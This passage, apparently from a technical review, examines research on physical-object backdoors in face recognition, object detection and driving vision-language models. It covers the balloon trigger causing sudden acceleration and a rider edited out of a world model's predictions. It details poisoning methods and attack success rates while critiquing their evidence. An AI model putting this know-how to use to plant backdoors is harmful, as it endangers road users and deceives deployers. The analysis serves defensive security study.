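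With 20 real and 20 edited photographs, the sunglasses worked in every test photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, at least one photograph still failed with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less effective, though with 80 or more poisoned images they worked in at least one photograph of each person. The glasses worked in some photographs that showed them almost from the side. Each person had only five test photographs for each pair of glasses, so even a 100% success rate has an interval of 57% to 100%.

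### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues described those results as mixed and ran a much larger test. They recruited ten volunteers and chose seven triggers that anyone can buy: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs indoors and outdoors, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one.

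They took three networks already trained to recognise faces (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet), replaced the last layer of each, and retrained only the last two layers to identify the volunteers. The attacker could add mislabelled photographs but could not control training, which included random flips, rotations and shifts. The table gives attack success followed by accuracy on photographs without a trigger, both in percent, when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. Each figure is an average over ten target people.

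| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100 / 98 | 98 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 81 / 94 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 58 / 89 | 85 / 63 |

Clean models were 99–100% accurate, and several of these backdoors lowered accuracy by up to ten points on ResNet50 and DenseNet. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice the drop. On VGG16, six triggers worked almost perfectly and reduced accuracy only a little. The earrings were much weaker. Poisoning 40% of the data raised their success rate only to 80% and lowered accuracy to 75%.

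The test photographs showed the same ten volunteers, wearing the same objects, as the training photographs. The results therefore measure whether a trigger works in new photographs of those people, which is easier than Chen and colleagues' test on unfamiliar faces. In a small video experiment, the team filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting with a different phone, and the backdoor worked in 95% of the extracted faces. This only partly addresses the limitation, because the people were still familiar and frames from the same video are not independent trials.

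The team also put a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, and reported about 90% success in a nine-class object classifier. This result is harder to interpret because the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The model could have learned to recognise the researchers' rooms or camera instead of the sticker. Testing it on photographs of the same objects without stickers would settle the question.

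### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about as large as the tattoos, so size was an unlikely explanation. Wenger and colleagues suspected the earrings' position instead. They made class activation maps, a kind of saliency map, and found that the model with the earring backdoor still relied heavily on the middle of the face.

They then used image editing to move the earring to different angles and distances from the centre of the face. For each position, they trained three models with different target people. The attack's success rate fell as the earring moved outwards. On VGG16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with the earring in the middle of the face. When the sunglasses and bandana were moved from the face to the neck, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

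On DenseNet, attacks using sunglasses at the neck succeeded 100% of the time and those using the bandana 95%, but accuracy on photographs without a trigger fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. Wenger and colleagues found that models with off-face triggers tended to assign ordinary photographs to the target person. Their explanation is that the model can't make good use of the trigger, so it associates some of the volunteers' facial features with the target label instead. Many of the apparent successes may therefore have depended little on the sunglasses or bandana.

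The training method probably contributed to this limitation. The team left the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers had learned to recognise people by their faces, so the new layers received little information about the ears or neck. An attacker who trained the whole network might find it easier to plant triggers away from the face, but the team did not test this.

### Poor photographs and weaker attackers

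To imitate poor cameras and slow connections, the team blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise, but left the training photographs unchanged. The bandana and sunglasses triggers kept working even when the distortion was strong enough to visibly lower the model's accuracy. For some smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with the model's accuracy. These results fit the earlier calculations for solid, high-contrast shapes.

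The strongest blur used a window 40 pixels wide, compared with a focus error of half a pixel in the phone example, so the test covered much more than ordinary camera faults. The plots don't show the false activation rate, so degraded faces alone may account for some of the successes.

Wenger and colleagues then combined photographs of their ten volunteers with photographs of 65 public figures and let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs. A quarter of these carried a trigger and were labeled with the name of a public figure. On VGG16, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana, 97% with the outline tattoo, 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape. In further tests with up to 500 people, the success rates for the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

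The last limitation was that the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the trigger. To get around this, the team edited in the sunglasses and bandana mentioned earlier, which it had cut out of photographs taken against a blank background. The real objects activated the resulting backdoors, so an attacker with image-editing software could plant this kind of backdoor without persuading anyone to pose.

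### Objects drawn by an image generator

Pasting the same cut-out into every training image captures little of how the object's appearance varies. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* describes an automated method that varies the object's size, position and lighting from picture to picture. A language model suggests objects that would look natural beside every class in a dataset, an image generator draws the chosen object into some of the pictures, and a VLM checks the results.

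The researchers tested the resulting backdoors on 100 photographs of each real object. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for a ResNet-18 classifier at different poisoning rates. They used the first two objects with a dog-breed classifier and the others with a food classifier.

| Real object | 5% poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | 65 | 79 | 83 | 89 |
| Dog harness | 61 | 70 | 79 | 83 |
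| Nuts | 60 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| Strawberry | 62 | 69 | 72 | 83 |

A success rate of 65% in 100 photographs has a confidence interval of about 55% to 74%. The improvement with more poisoning is therefore well supported, but the differences between objects at 5% poisoning could be due to chance. A second network, VGG19-BN, gave similar results, except that the nuts and strawberry reached 100% at the highest poisoning rate. Training on images with generated objects also led to higher success on real objects than training on images with pasted objects.

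Natural-looking triggers have a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary users could activate these backdoors by accident. Many dogs wear harnesses, and many desserts contain strawberries. A tester should photograph several different harnesses, including some on dogs unrelated to the attack.

The print test used patterns that had not been photographed for training. At 5% poisoning, a faintly blended picture succeeded on 26% of photographed dog prints and 33% of food prints. A hidden pattern that differs from image to image succeeded on none of the dog prints and 7% of the food prints. The black-and-white grid also failed on every dog print, but the classifier still identified the correct breed in 81% of those photographs. The prints were therefore clear enough to show the dog, and the failure was specific to the trigger. The samples were small, however. The percentages are consistent with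 42 dog prints and 30 food prints, and a rate of 33% in 30 photographs has an interval of 19% to 51%.

A trigger's survival can also depend on what the attacker wants the model to do. The same researchers trained an object detector, YOLOv4, to respond to the trigger by either missing every object in the picture or labelling them all as aeroplanes. Here the attack success rate is the share of objects affected, so one photograph can contribute several results. With 10% of the training data poisoned, a printed grid made the detector miss 80% of objects in the first attack but label only 27% as aeroplanes in the second.

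Real objects used as triggers followed the same pattern. With a lemon or a beach ball as the trigger, the detector missed 97–99% of objects in the disappearance attack and labelled 70–80% as aeroplanes in the misclassification attack, across poisoning rates of 10% and 20%. The researchers suggest that disappearance is easier because the detector only has to treat an object as background, whereas in the other attack it has to find the object and then mislabel it. A clean detector also misses some objects, particularly if a beach ball partly hides them, so the disappearance figures would be more informative alongside a clean model's results on the same photographs.

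The third task was face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. The trigger had to make the system match anyone to a chosen target. The table gives success rates in percent with 1% of the training photographs poisoned.

| Trigger | Edited image | Photographed print | Real object or print on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana, generated | 99.0 | 94.5 | 91.6 |
| Green glasses, generated | 91.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
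| Green glasses, blended | 91.3 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Chessboard patch | 84.8 | 58.1 | 68.8 |

The two kinds of glasses did equally well on edited images but differed by about 17 points with real glasses, a gap that testing only edited images would have missed. Variation in the generated glasses may explain the gap, but so may blending, which made the other glasses fainter in training. The baseline is also uncertain. Two other triggers, a wave pattern and a warp, scored only 48–49% on both edited images and prints. If those triggers did nothing, about half of all attempts may succeed without a working backdoor, and 63% would be a weak result.

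The study also degraded edited dog pictures with blur, JPEG compression and noise. The generated flower did best overall, while almost all the invisible triggers failed under compression and noise. The result for noise conflicts with the earlier calculation, in which a faint pattern spread over many pixels stands out clearly from random noise. That calculation was for a detector that adds up all the evidence, and a network trained on clean pictures may not do that.

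### Backdoors whose training images never show the object

In one attack from *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a real tennis ball beside a cat activates a backdoor that makes the model label the cat "koala". The attacker photographs cats with tennis balls but keeps those pictures out of the dataset. Instead, they slightly alter some correctly labelled koala pictures so that training on them changes the model almost as if it had trained on the cat pictures labelled "koala".

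The paper tests three ways to compute the alterations. One matches the parameters that the model would reach by training on the mislabelled photographs, another matches the direction of its training updates, and the third matches the features it extracts from the images. No pixel changes by more than 16 levels in the main tests. When the researchers magnified the changes, they saw shapes resembling sunglasses in the altered images of faces and several features like tennis balls in an altered image of a koala.

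For faces, the researchers took 9,790 photographs of ten volunteers with seven triggers and added 90 public figures to the dataset. For animals, they took 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, phone or book and combined them with pictures of 45 other species. The attacker poisoned 26 to 30 images, under 0.3% of the training set. The table compares the version that matches training updates, which did best overall, with two dirty-label attacks. All figures are percentage success rates on photographs of real objects.

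| Real trigger | Part of network trained | Edited-in object, wrong label | Photographed object, wrong label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, faces | Last layer | 72.7 | 99.3 | 95.2 |
| Sunglasses, faces | Whole network | 17.3 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Fake beard, faces | Last layer | 85.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Fake beard, faces | Whole network | 59.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tennis ball, animals | Last layer | 72.6 | 89.9 | 95.1 |
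| Tennis ball, animals | Whole network | 26.6 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Phone, animals | Last layer | 35.0 | 77.9 | 87.1 |
| Phone, animals | Whole network | 1.2 | 56.4 | 61.5 |

These figures qualify Wenger and colleagues' finding that edited-in objects are an adequate substitute in training. Their models kept most of the original face-recognition layers, which may already have represented edited and real sunglasses similarly. Training the whole network gives it more freedom to learn peculiarities of the pasted picture, such as its fixed lighting. The number of poisoned examples also differs greatly, since Wenger and colleagues reported near-perfect results with 15–25% of the data poisoned. Testing a backdoor with edited-in sunglasses therefore doesn't show whether real ones will activate it.

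The clean-label results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers used half of the trigger photographs to compute the alterations, then measured success on all of them. Each attack also targeted only one class, so a tennis ball, for example, had to work as a trigger only when it was beside a cat.

The attacker also needs to know the victim's architecture. When the researchers computed alterations for one architecture and trained a different one, the tennis ball trigger worked at most 2.4% of the time. Alterations computed for four architectures together worked 87–94% of the time on three of them and 37% on the fourth, a small transformer. With these, the attacker doesn't need to know which of the four the victim uses, but the researchers didn't test an architecture outside that group.

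### What nearby faces say about roads

The face experiments provide good evidence that ordinary objects can be triggers in varied light and on different people. They are a poor guide to how far away a trigger can work, because face-recognition software usually crops the face and scales it to a standard size. If a crop 20 cm across fills 224 pixels, 14 cm sunglasses span about 157 pixels whether the person is half a metre or two metres from the phone. That is about twenty times the width of the balloon 10 metres from the car after the camera image is shrunk. Cropping and enlarging the balloon in driving software would not restore detail that the camera never recorded.

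The cut-out also keeps the trigger in a predictable place, since sunglasses sit across the eyes, whereas a tennis ball can be anywhere around a cat and look large or small. In the clean-label paper's comparison, attacks using photographed objects and wrong labels succeeded at least 99% of the time on faces but 56–73% on animals when the researchers trained the whole network. The two tasks also used different networks and objects, so position and size may not fully explain the difference. Still, a road scene resembles the animal task more closely than the face task.

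The earrings' failure is less likely to carry over to driving models. A face-recognition model can ignore everything beyond the face, but a driving model has to respond to pedestrians, signs and obstacles across much of the picture. A roadside object may therefore influence a driving model more than an earring influences a face-recognition model, if it appears large enough in the image.

A trigger's position and realism also matter for object detectors, which process whole scenes. *DETOUR* (2026) finds that a backdoor becomes much less effective as the trigger moves away from the locations used in training. *BadDet+* cites a 2024 study by Doan and colleagues in which backdoors trained with artificial triggers carried over poorly to real traffic signs. To address this, they added pictures of physical triggers to the training data.

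Some triggers may avoid part of the distance problem. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses interactions between objects as the trigger, so the model doesn't depend on the fine appearance of one small object. On four real-world videos with varied disturbances, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with two detectors. On two more videos with longer distances and more extreme angles, success fell by 5%. The paper contrasts this with a 10-metre limit in earlier work. These six videos are evidence that longer-range attacks are possible, but weaker evidence of how reliably they work on a new road.

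## An ordinary object in the road as the trigger for a driving assistant

A driving vision-language model (VLM) receives images from a car's cameras and answers in text. It might describe the scene, point out a hazard or recommend slowing down for a pedestrian. In their BadVLMDriver attack, Ni and colleagues trained two VLMs to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when an ordinary object, such as a red balloon, was in view. These recommendations are only text, so the danger depends on the software that turns them into motion.

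### From an answer to the pedals

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues) divides driving software into three layers. The perception layer finds vehicles, people and lane markings. The prediction and planning layer estimates what other road users will do and produces a path for the car, often as a series of target positions and speeds. The control layer turns those targets into throttle, brake and steering commands. A sentence such as "slow down" can't go straight to the control layer, because it doesn't specify how much or how soon.

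Researchers have connected VLMs to these layers in several ways. In *DriveVLM*, Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024) paired a VLM with a conventional driving system and installed both in a production vehicle. According to *ETA* (2025), the VLM runs in the background and predicts a rough path, which the faster conventional system refines. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), the VLM sets the desired speed and following distance for a conventional controller. A backdoored VLM could raise the desired speed, but the controller would still calculate the throttle.

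A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs the car's path directly. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation and then predicts the car's path over about the next six seconds, as points a tenth of a second apart, all in 99 milliseconds. An attacker could poison the paths in such a model's training data and leave the explanations unchanged.

### What companies use in 2026

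Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as a source of high-level "hints" for unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo considers them too slow for real-time control, so a faster system that combines cameras, lidar and radar handles moment-to-moment driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the VLM can prompt the car to take another route. The VLM and the faster system both feed a decoder that generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path.

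NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a driver-assistance system, so a person still has to supervise it. An AI model does the core driving, and a conventional safety system runs in parallel. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo VLA is deployed on the AI side. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* adds that the Alpamayo models serve as teachers for smaller production models and don't run in vehicles directly.

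The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) has removed the language step from its VLA 2.0, which goes directly from vision to action, so a trigger has no written advice to alter. XPENG still calls it a supervised system and names Volkswagen as its first customer. Its competitor Li Auto began sending its own VLA 2.0 to nearly one million users in September, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026).

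BadVLMDriver assumes that an outside supplier provides the VLM and that the car follows the VLM's written decisions. The first assumption is realistic, since Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen both take driving software from other companies. The second does not fit Waymo's or XPENG's systems well, because Waymo's VLM is one of several inputs and XPENG's model does not produce written decisions.

Another difference is that Waymo, Li Auto and apparently NVIDIA train smaller models to imitate larger ones (distillation). The smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs on a set of training scenes, so it would probably learn a backdoor only if some of those scenes contain the trigger. Road footage has plenty of traffic cones but few red balloons. A backdoor triggered by a cone may therefore be more likely to reach the car than one triggered by a balloon, though this still needs to be tested.

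### Training on matched pairs

The attacker in BadVLMDriver supplies the finished VLM and so controls its training. An image editor adds the trigger object, such as a cone, to ordinary road pictures. The clean VLM recommends an action for each edited picture, and a language model replaces that action with the dangerous one. The rest of the answer still fits the scene and may mention a particular car next to the cone.

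For every edited picture, the training data also includes the original picture with its normal answer. The loss combines the two groups:

$$L=-\alpha\sum_i\log p_\theta(y'_i\mid x'_i)-(1-\alpha)\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x'_i$ is an edited picture with the dangerous answer $y'_i$, and $x_i$ is the original with its normal answer $y_i$. The weight α balances learning the backdoor against preserving ordinary behaviour. (The formula leaves out the user's question, which accompanies every picture.)

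Ni and colleagues ran one test without the original pictures and another in which every edited picture had nearly the same stock answer. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, one of the two VLMs. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the false activation rate, both in percent.

| Object and behaviour | Full method | Stock answers | No original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, brake | 70.5 / 1.1 | 95.0 / 64.7 | 100 / 100 |
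| Football, accelerate | 65.2 / 0.5 | 97.3 / 82.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Balloon, brake | 80.4 / 0.3 | 96.2 / 34.9 | 98.4 / 96.3 |
| Balloon, accelerate | 83.3 / 0.3 | 96.1 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 |

When trained without the original images, the model gave the dangerous answer for 96–100% of ordinary images. Every picture in its training data had that answer, so it could minimise the loss by always giving it, without detecting the object. Attack success alone would make this useless backdoor look like the best of the three.

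The two pictures in a matched pair show nearly the same road, weather and other vehicles but have different answers, so the model has to find what distinguishes them, most obviously the added object. Pairs weren't enough when the answers were stock sentences. In that case, with a football as the trigger and sudden acceleration as the dangerous answer, the object raised the rate of that answer by only about 15 percentage points, compared with 65 for the full method. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the simple, repeated answer and gave it whatever the picture showed.

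The two pictures may also differ in the traces left by the image editor. This kind of editor redraws the whole image, so the traces can appear far from the balloon or cone. To check whether the model responds to them, a tester could have the same editor add something harmless, such as a bench, and see whether the advice changes.

### A thousand edited road pictures

The larger of the two tests used 1,000 nuScenes images kept out of training, with objects added by the same editor. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

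| Edited-in object | LLaVA, brake | LLaVA, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Balloon | 80.4 | 89.5 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Football | 70.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Rose | 67.6 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 64.7 |

The rates average 74% for LLaVA and 67% for MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest that LLaVA did better because they could adjust its language model during training, whereas MiniGPT-4's stayed fixed. The two VLMs differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

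The image-editing model may have caused some of the failures by drawing a hydrant badly or too small to see, which would leave the VLM little to detect. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their poisoned examples depends on the editing model. A person could check which test pictures contain a recognisable object and report the success rate for those separately.

The results also include two different sets of figures for what should be the same setup, the balloon paired with sudden acceleration. The main results give 89.5% success and 1.1% false activations, while the comparison of training methods gives 83.3% and 0.3%. The other three combinations that appear in both places match exactly. The discrepancy is unexplained and could come from a second training run or a reporting error.

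False activation rates ranged from 0% to 3.7%. If a car sent one request per second, a 1.1% rate would produce about 40 false recommendations to accelerate suddenly in an hour of ordinary driving. They would probably come in bursts, because neighbouring frames look alike, but a test driver would soon notice them. For several objects, MiniGPT-4 produced none in 1,000 images, but the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 11 an hour.

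### Photographs of real objects

Ni and colleagues then tested LLaVA on photographs of real cones, footballs and red balloons. They took some of the photographs themselves and collected the rest online. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those for edited pictures.

| Object | Stated number of photographs | Brake, edited | Brake, real | Accelerate, edited | Accelerate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
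| Traffic cone | 25 | 89.3 | 70.0 | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| Red balloon | 100 | 80.4 | 70.0 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| Football | 25 | 70.5 | 92.0 | 65.2 | 92.0 |

The 92% for the balloon and sudden acceleration is the study's main result and, with 100 photographs, its best supported. It shows that a backdoor learned only from edited-in balloons can respond to real ones. Editing traces are also unlikely to explain the whole effect, since these photographs had not been through the editor.

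Results from edited pictures poorly predicted results from real photographs. The cone worked much worse as a trigger in real photographs, and the football worked much better. The editor may have drawn cones that were unusually easy to recognise and footballs that were unusually hard to recognise, or the real footballs may have been closer to the camera.

The cone figures also don't fit a set of 25 photographs, because 70% would require 17.5 successes and 65% would require 16.25. The latest version of the paper still gives these figures. Ni and colleagues may have used 20 cone photographs, which would make the counts 14 and 13, or they may have averaged several runs. With 20 photographs, the confidence interval for the 65% figure would be about 43% to 82%. The football's 92% fits 23 successes in 25, and the balloon figures fit 100 photographs.

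The test is probably easier with photographs found online than it would be on a road. Someone who photographs a child with a balloon usually stands close and puts the child near the centre. A car's camera takes in the whole street, and a balloon 10 metres ahead may be only about 8 pixels wide in the image the VLM receives. The test photographs cover a range of distances, but Ni and colleagues don't report separate success rates for near and far objects.

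They show some failures, mostly in complicated scenes, including one with many parked or passing bicycles. These failures matter because a pedestrian with a balloon is more likely to be on a busy street than alone on an empty road.

The paper's introduction pairs the 92% with a false attack rate of 0.3% "in real-world data". But Ni and colleagues measured false activations on the unedited nuScenes images, not on photographs of the same people without balloons. The nuScenes images differ from the balloon photographs in camera, distance and subject, so the 0.3% does not rule out the possibility that something else about the balloon photographs made the model more likely to recommend acceleration.

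The study also has no control showing how a clean model responds to the triggers. It compares clean and backdoored versions of LLaVA only on VQAv2 and GQA, two sets of general questions about pictures, where their scores differ by less than half a point. This is good evidence that the backdoor leaves general ability intact, but it doesn't show whether the backdoored model's ordinary driving advice is still sound.

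### Whether the car would act on the advice

Ni and colleagues tested general-purpose VLMs that answered questions about single pictures and did not move a vehicle. The examples on their project page are all written recommendations. A real driving system would also receive the car's speed, its route and recent camera frames.

Later work gives a reason to doubt that altered words would always alter the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the explanations that four driving VLAs write before choosing a path. In one example, a decision to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk became a statement that the way was clear. The camera images stayed the same. To allow for models that react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the original meaning and calculated:

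$$\Delta=D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{original}})$$

*D* measures the distance between two predicted paths, and each *a* is the path that follows one version of the explanation. Reversing the explanation's meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found something similar by changing models' training data. Removing written reasoning barely affected their planning scores, but removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply.

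A backdoor that changes only a VLA's explanation might therefore have little effect on how the car drives. But the path still depends on the images, which contain the trigger. An attacker who poisoned the paths could make the car swerve while the explanation stayed normal, and someone monitoring the text would miss it. Written advice matters far more in designs where the planner gets its target speed from the VLM.

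The attack must then get past any system that checks the planned path. At Waymo, a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. Lidar and radar would also detect a pedestrian regardless of the VLM's output. Not all research systems have such protection. *VLM-CASE* reviews several ways of connecting VLMs to driving and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

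An automatic emergency brake usually acts later than a path check, when a collision is already close, and by then a short burst of acceleration may have used up the room to stop. If a car travels at speed *v*, accelerates at *a* for *t* seconds and then brakes at *b*, it covers:

$$s=vt+\tfrac12at^2+\frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}$$

Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the emergency brake takes over after one second, slowing the car at 8 m/s². If the car holds its speed during that second, it stops after 18.8 metres. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² instead, it needs 25.1 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. These values are illustrative and ignore the time the brakes take to build up pressure, but they show that an emergency brake can work as designed and still not stop the car in time.

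Sudden braking may be harder to block than attacks that look more dangerous. Ni and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the vehicle behind. An emergency brake prevents collisions with things in front, so it would not cancel a stop. A path checker could reject needlessly hard braking, but it has to allow the same manoeuvre when a child runs into the road.

Software below the planner can also contain a backdoor. Burbano and colleagues planted one in an adaptive cruise controller by poisoning the data used to tune it. The trigger was another car speeding up and slowing down in a particular rhythm. This manoeuvre caused a crash every time with the poisoned controller and never with a clean one. A tester can't assume that the lower layers are free of backdoors just because they contain no neural network.

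### Tests on newer driving models

Nobody appears to have repeated the balloon experiment on a current driving VLM or VLA, so the 92% is still an early result from one group. Ni and colleagues presented it as a workshop poster in 2024. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks the same kind of model but uses graffiti and text as triggers.

The closest newer experiment is *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), which targets a video world model that predicts the next few frames of a drive from the last few. A second model chooses the car's path from the world model's internal representation of the future. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet, edited into four consecutive frames. In the poisoned training clips, the next four frames are the unedited originals, so the rider vanishes. The world model learns to predict an empty road whenever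 the rider appears, and the path model, which was trained only on clean paths, keeps the car going.

Shuai and colleagues ran the control missing from the balloon study by also showing the rider to a clean model. They counted how often each model kept going when it should have slowed or stopped.

| Model | Rider in all four frames | Rider in some or all frames |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.5% | 8.7% |
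| 2.5% of clips poisoned | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| 5% of clips poisoned | 90.3% | 75.3% |

With 5% poisoning, the attack's success rate falls from 90% when the rider is in every frame to 75% when some clips show the rider only briefly. The clean model also fails less often on the second set, so the part of the success rate due to the backdoor falls only from about 73 percentage points to 67. A parked van could easily hide a real rider for a frame or two, so this kind of partial view is worth testing.

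They also tried two look-alikes on the model with 5% poisoning. A rider in blue clothes produced the unsafe path 29.7% of the time and a yellow bicycle 36.8%. Both rates are well below the chosen rider's 90.3%, so the backdoor is fairly specific to that rider. They are also above the clean model's 17.5%, but that figure is for the yellow-helmeted rider. Without the clean model's rates for the look-alikes, it's unclear how much of the excess comes from the backdoor.

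The study by Shuai and colleagues is better evidence than the balloon study that a trigger can change the path a driving assistant plans as well as the sentence it writes. It is weaker evidence about physical triggers, because the rider was always edited into the video rather than filmed on the road. The paths were also measured on recorded drives, so the car's choices could not affect what the camera showed next.

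## Reflections, graffiti, fluorescent ink and mud in driving systems

BadVLMDriver's balloons and footballs are conspicuous, and somebody has to bring them to the road. Other researchers have looked for triggers that people would overlook, such as a faint reflection, graffiti on a wall, ink that glows only under ultraviolet light, or mud. Some tested only edited images, while others photographed real objects or drove vehicles past them. The last column of the table uses the four levels of evidence from earlier, where level 1 is an edited image, level 3 is a photograph, and level 4 is a vehicle that acts on the model's output.

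| Trigger | In the training images | In the tests | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Software overlay | Software overlay | 1 |
| Graffiti with a translated question | Drawn by an image generator | Drawn by an image generator | 1 |
| Delivery rider in yellow | Edited into video frames | Edited into video frames | 1 |
| Fluorescent ink | Photographs of glowing ink pasted onto pictures of signs | Real ink on real signs | 3 |
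| Traffic cones | Edited in | Edited in, then real cones | 4 |
| Mud | Edited in | Edited in, then real mud, printed stickers and a dirty lens | 4 |

### Reflections that lengthen the answer

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to delay a driving model's answer, whereas most attacks on such models aim for a wrong answer. They used DriveLM, a public set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes, in which each question comes with pictures from six cameras around the car. In 10% of the training examples, they overlaid a faint picture of an object on the front-camera view and put an irrelevant passage before the correct answer. The passage was either a funny story or a notice that the model needed updating.

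An attack succeeds if the model begins its answer with the passage. The table shows success rates (%) for the two VLMs, Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion).

| Reflected object | Qwen2-VL, story | Qwen2-VL, notice | LLaMA-Adapter, story | LLaMA-Adapter, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.5 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 0.0 | 19.5 | 13.4 | 28.9 |
| Bicycle | 21.5 | 38.5 | 24.0 | 42.9 |
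| Motorbike | 5.8 | 12.3 | 28.1 | 41.9 |
| Bird | 0.1 | 43.1 | 14.0 | 32.0 |
| Person | 0.0 | 35.7 | 22.6 | 35.8 |

(The paper's discussion swaps the two models' figures for the bicycle and the notice. These are the figures in its table.)

No combination worked even half the time, but a low rate doesn't always mean the model failed to detect the reflection. With the reflected person as the trigger, Qwen2-VL never wrote the story but wrote the notice 35.7% of the time, so success depends on what the attacker wants the model to write as well as on the trigger.

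Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% increased the attack's success rate from 2.9% to 70.9% with the bicycle on LLaMA-Adapter, and from 0.7% to 61.2% with the car. But at 5%, 15% and 20%, every score for the story is identical to the one for the notice, to two decimal places. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures probably come from one set of runs, and it is unclear which passage they belong to.

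Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words rather than seconds. With the motorbike and the story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. If all the extra words came from the 28% of cases in which the attack succeeded, each success added about 186 words. At an assumed speed of 40 words a second, that is a delay of nearly five seconds, but the ordinary answer would already take more than four, which is too long for a car to wait for advice on whether to brake. The notice, which had the highest success rates, is about ten words long as printed and would add a quarter of a second.

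The attack could still harm a system that uses a VLM for slower decisions, such as choosing another route. Limiting the answer's length would stop the delay but might cut off the useful part, which comes after the passage.

The backdoor partly carried over to other cameras. When trained on front-camera pictures, it succeeded 43.1% of the time with the reflection in the front view and 37.3% with the same kind of reflection in the rear view. A backdoor trained on the rear view rarely worked in the front view. Reflections of similar objects could also substitute for each other. For example, a model trained on bicycle reflections often responded to motorbike reflections.

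That flexibility would help an attacker, but it also makes accidental activation more likely, since windscreens routinely reflect dashboards, papers and passing lights. The results don't include a false activation rate for images with or without ordinary reflections.

Nobody photographed a real reflection for this study. The team used the method of *Reflection Backdoor*, described earlier, to add a picture *r* to the original image *x*:

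$$x' = x + \alpha\,(r \otimes k)$$

Here *k* is the filter and α sets the reflection's strength. The formula raises every pixel by an amount that does not depend on what lies behind the reflection. A real windscreen adds light before the camera compresses the brightness range, so the same reflection changes dark pixels much more than bright ones. A reflected bicycle might stand out against dark tarmac and disappear against the sky. An object reflected from inside the car would probably be out of focus, because it is much closer than the road, and it would stay still in the picture while the road moved past. Many car cameras have a hood against the glass to block such reflections. A tester would need the actual camera behind the actual windscreen to find out how much of the trigger is left.

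### Graffiti that adds little to a translated question

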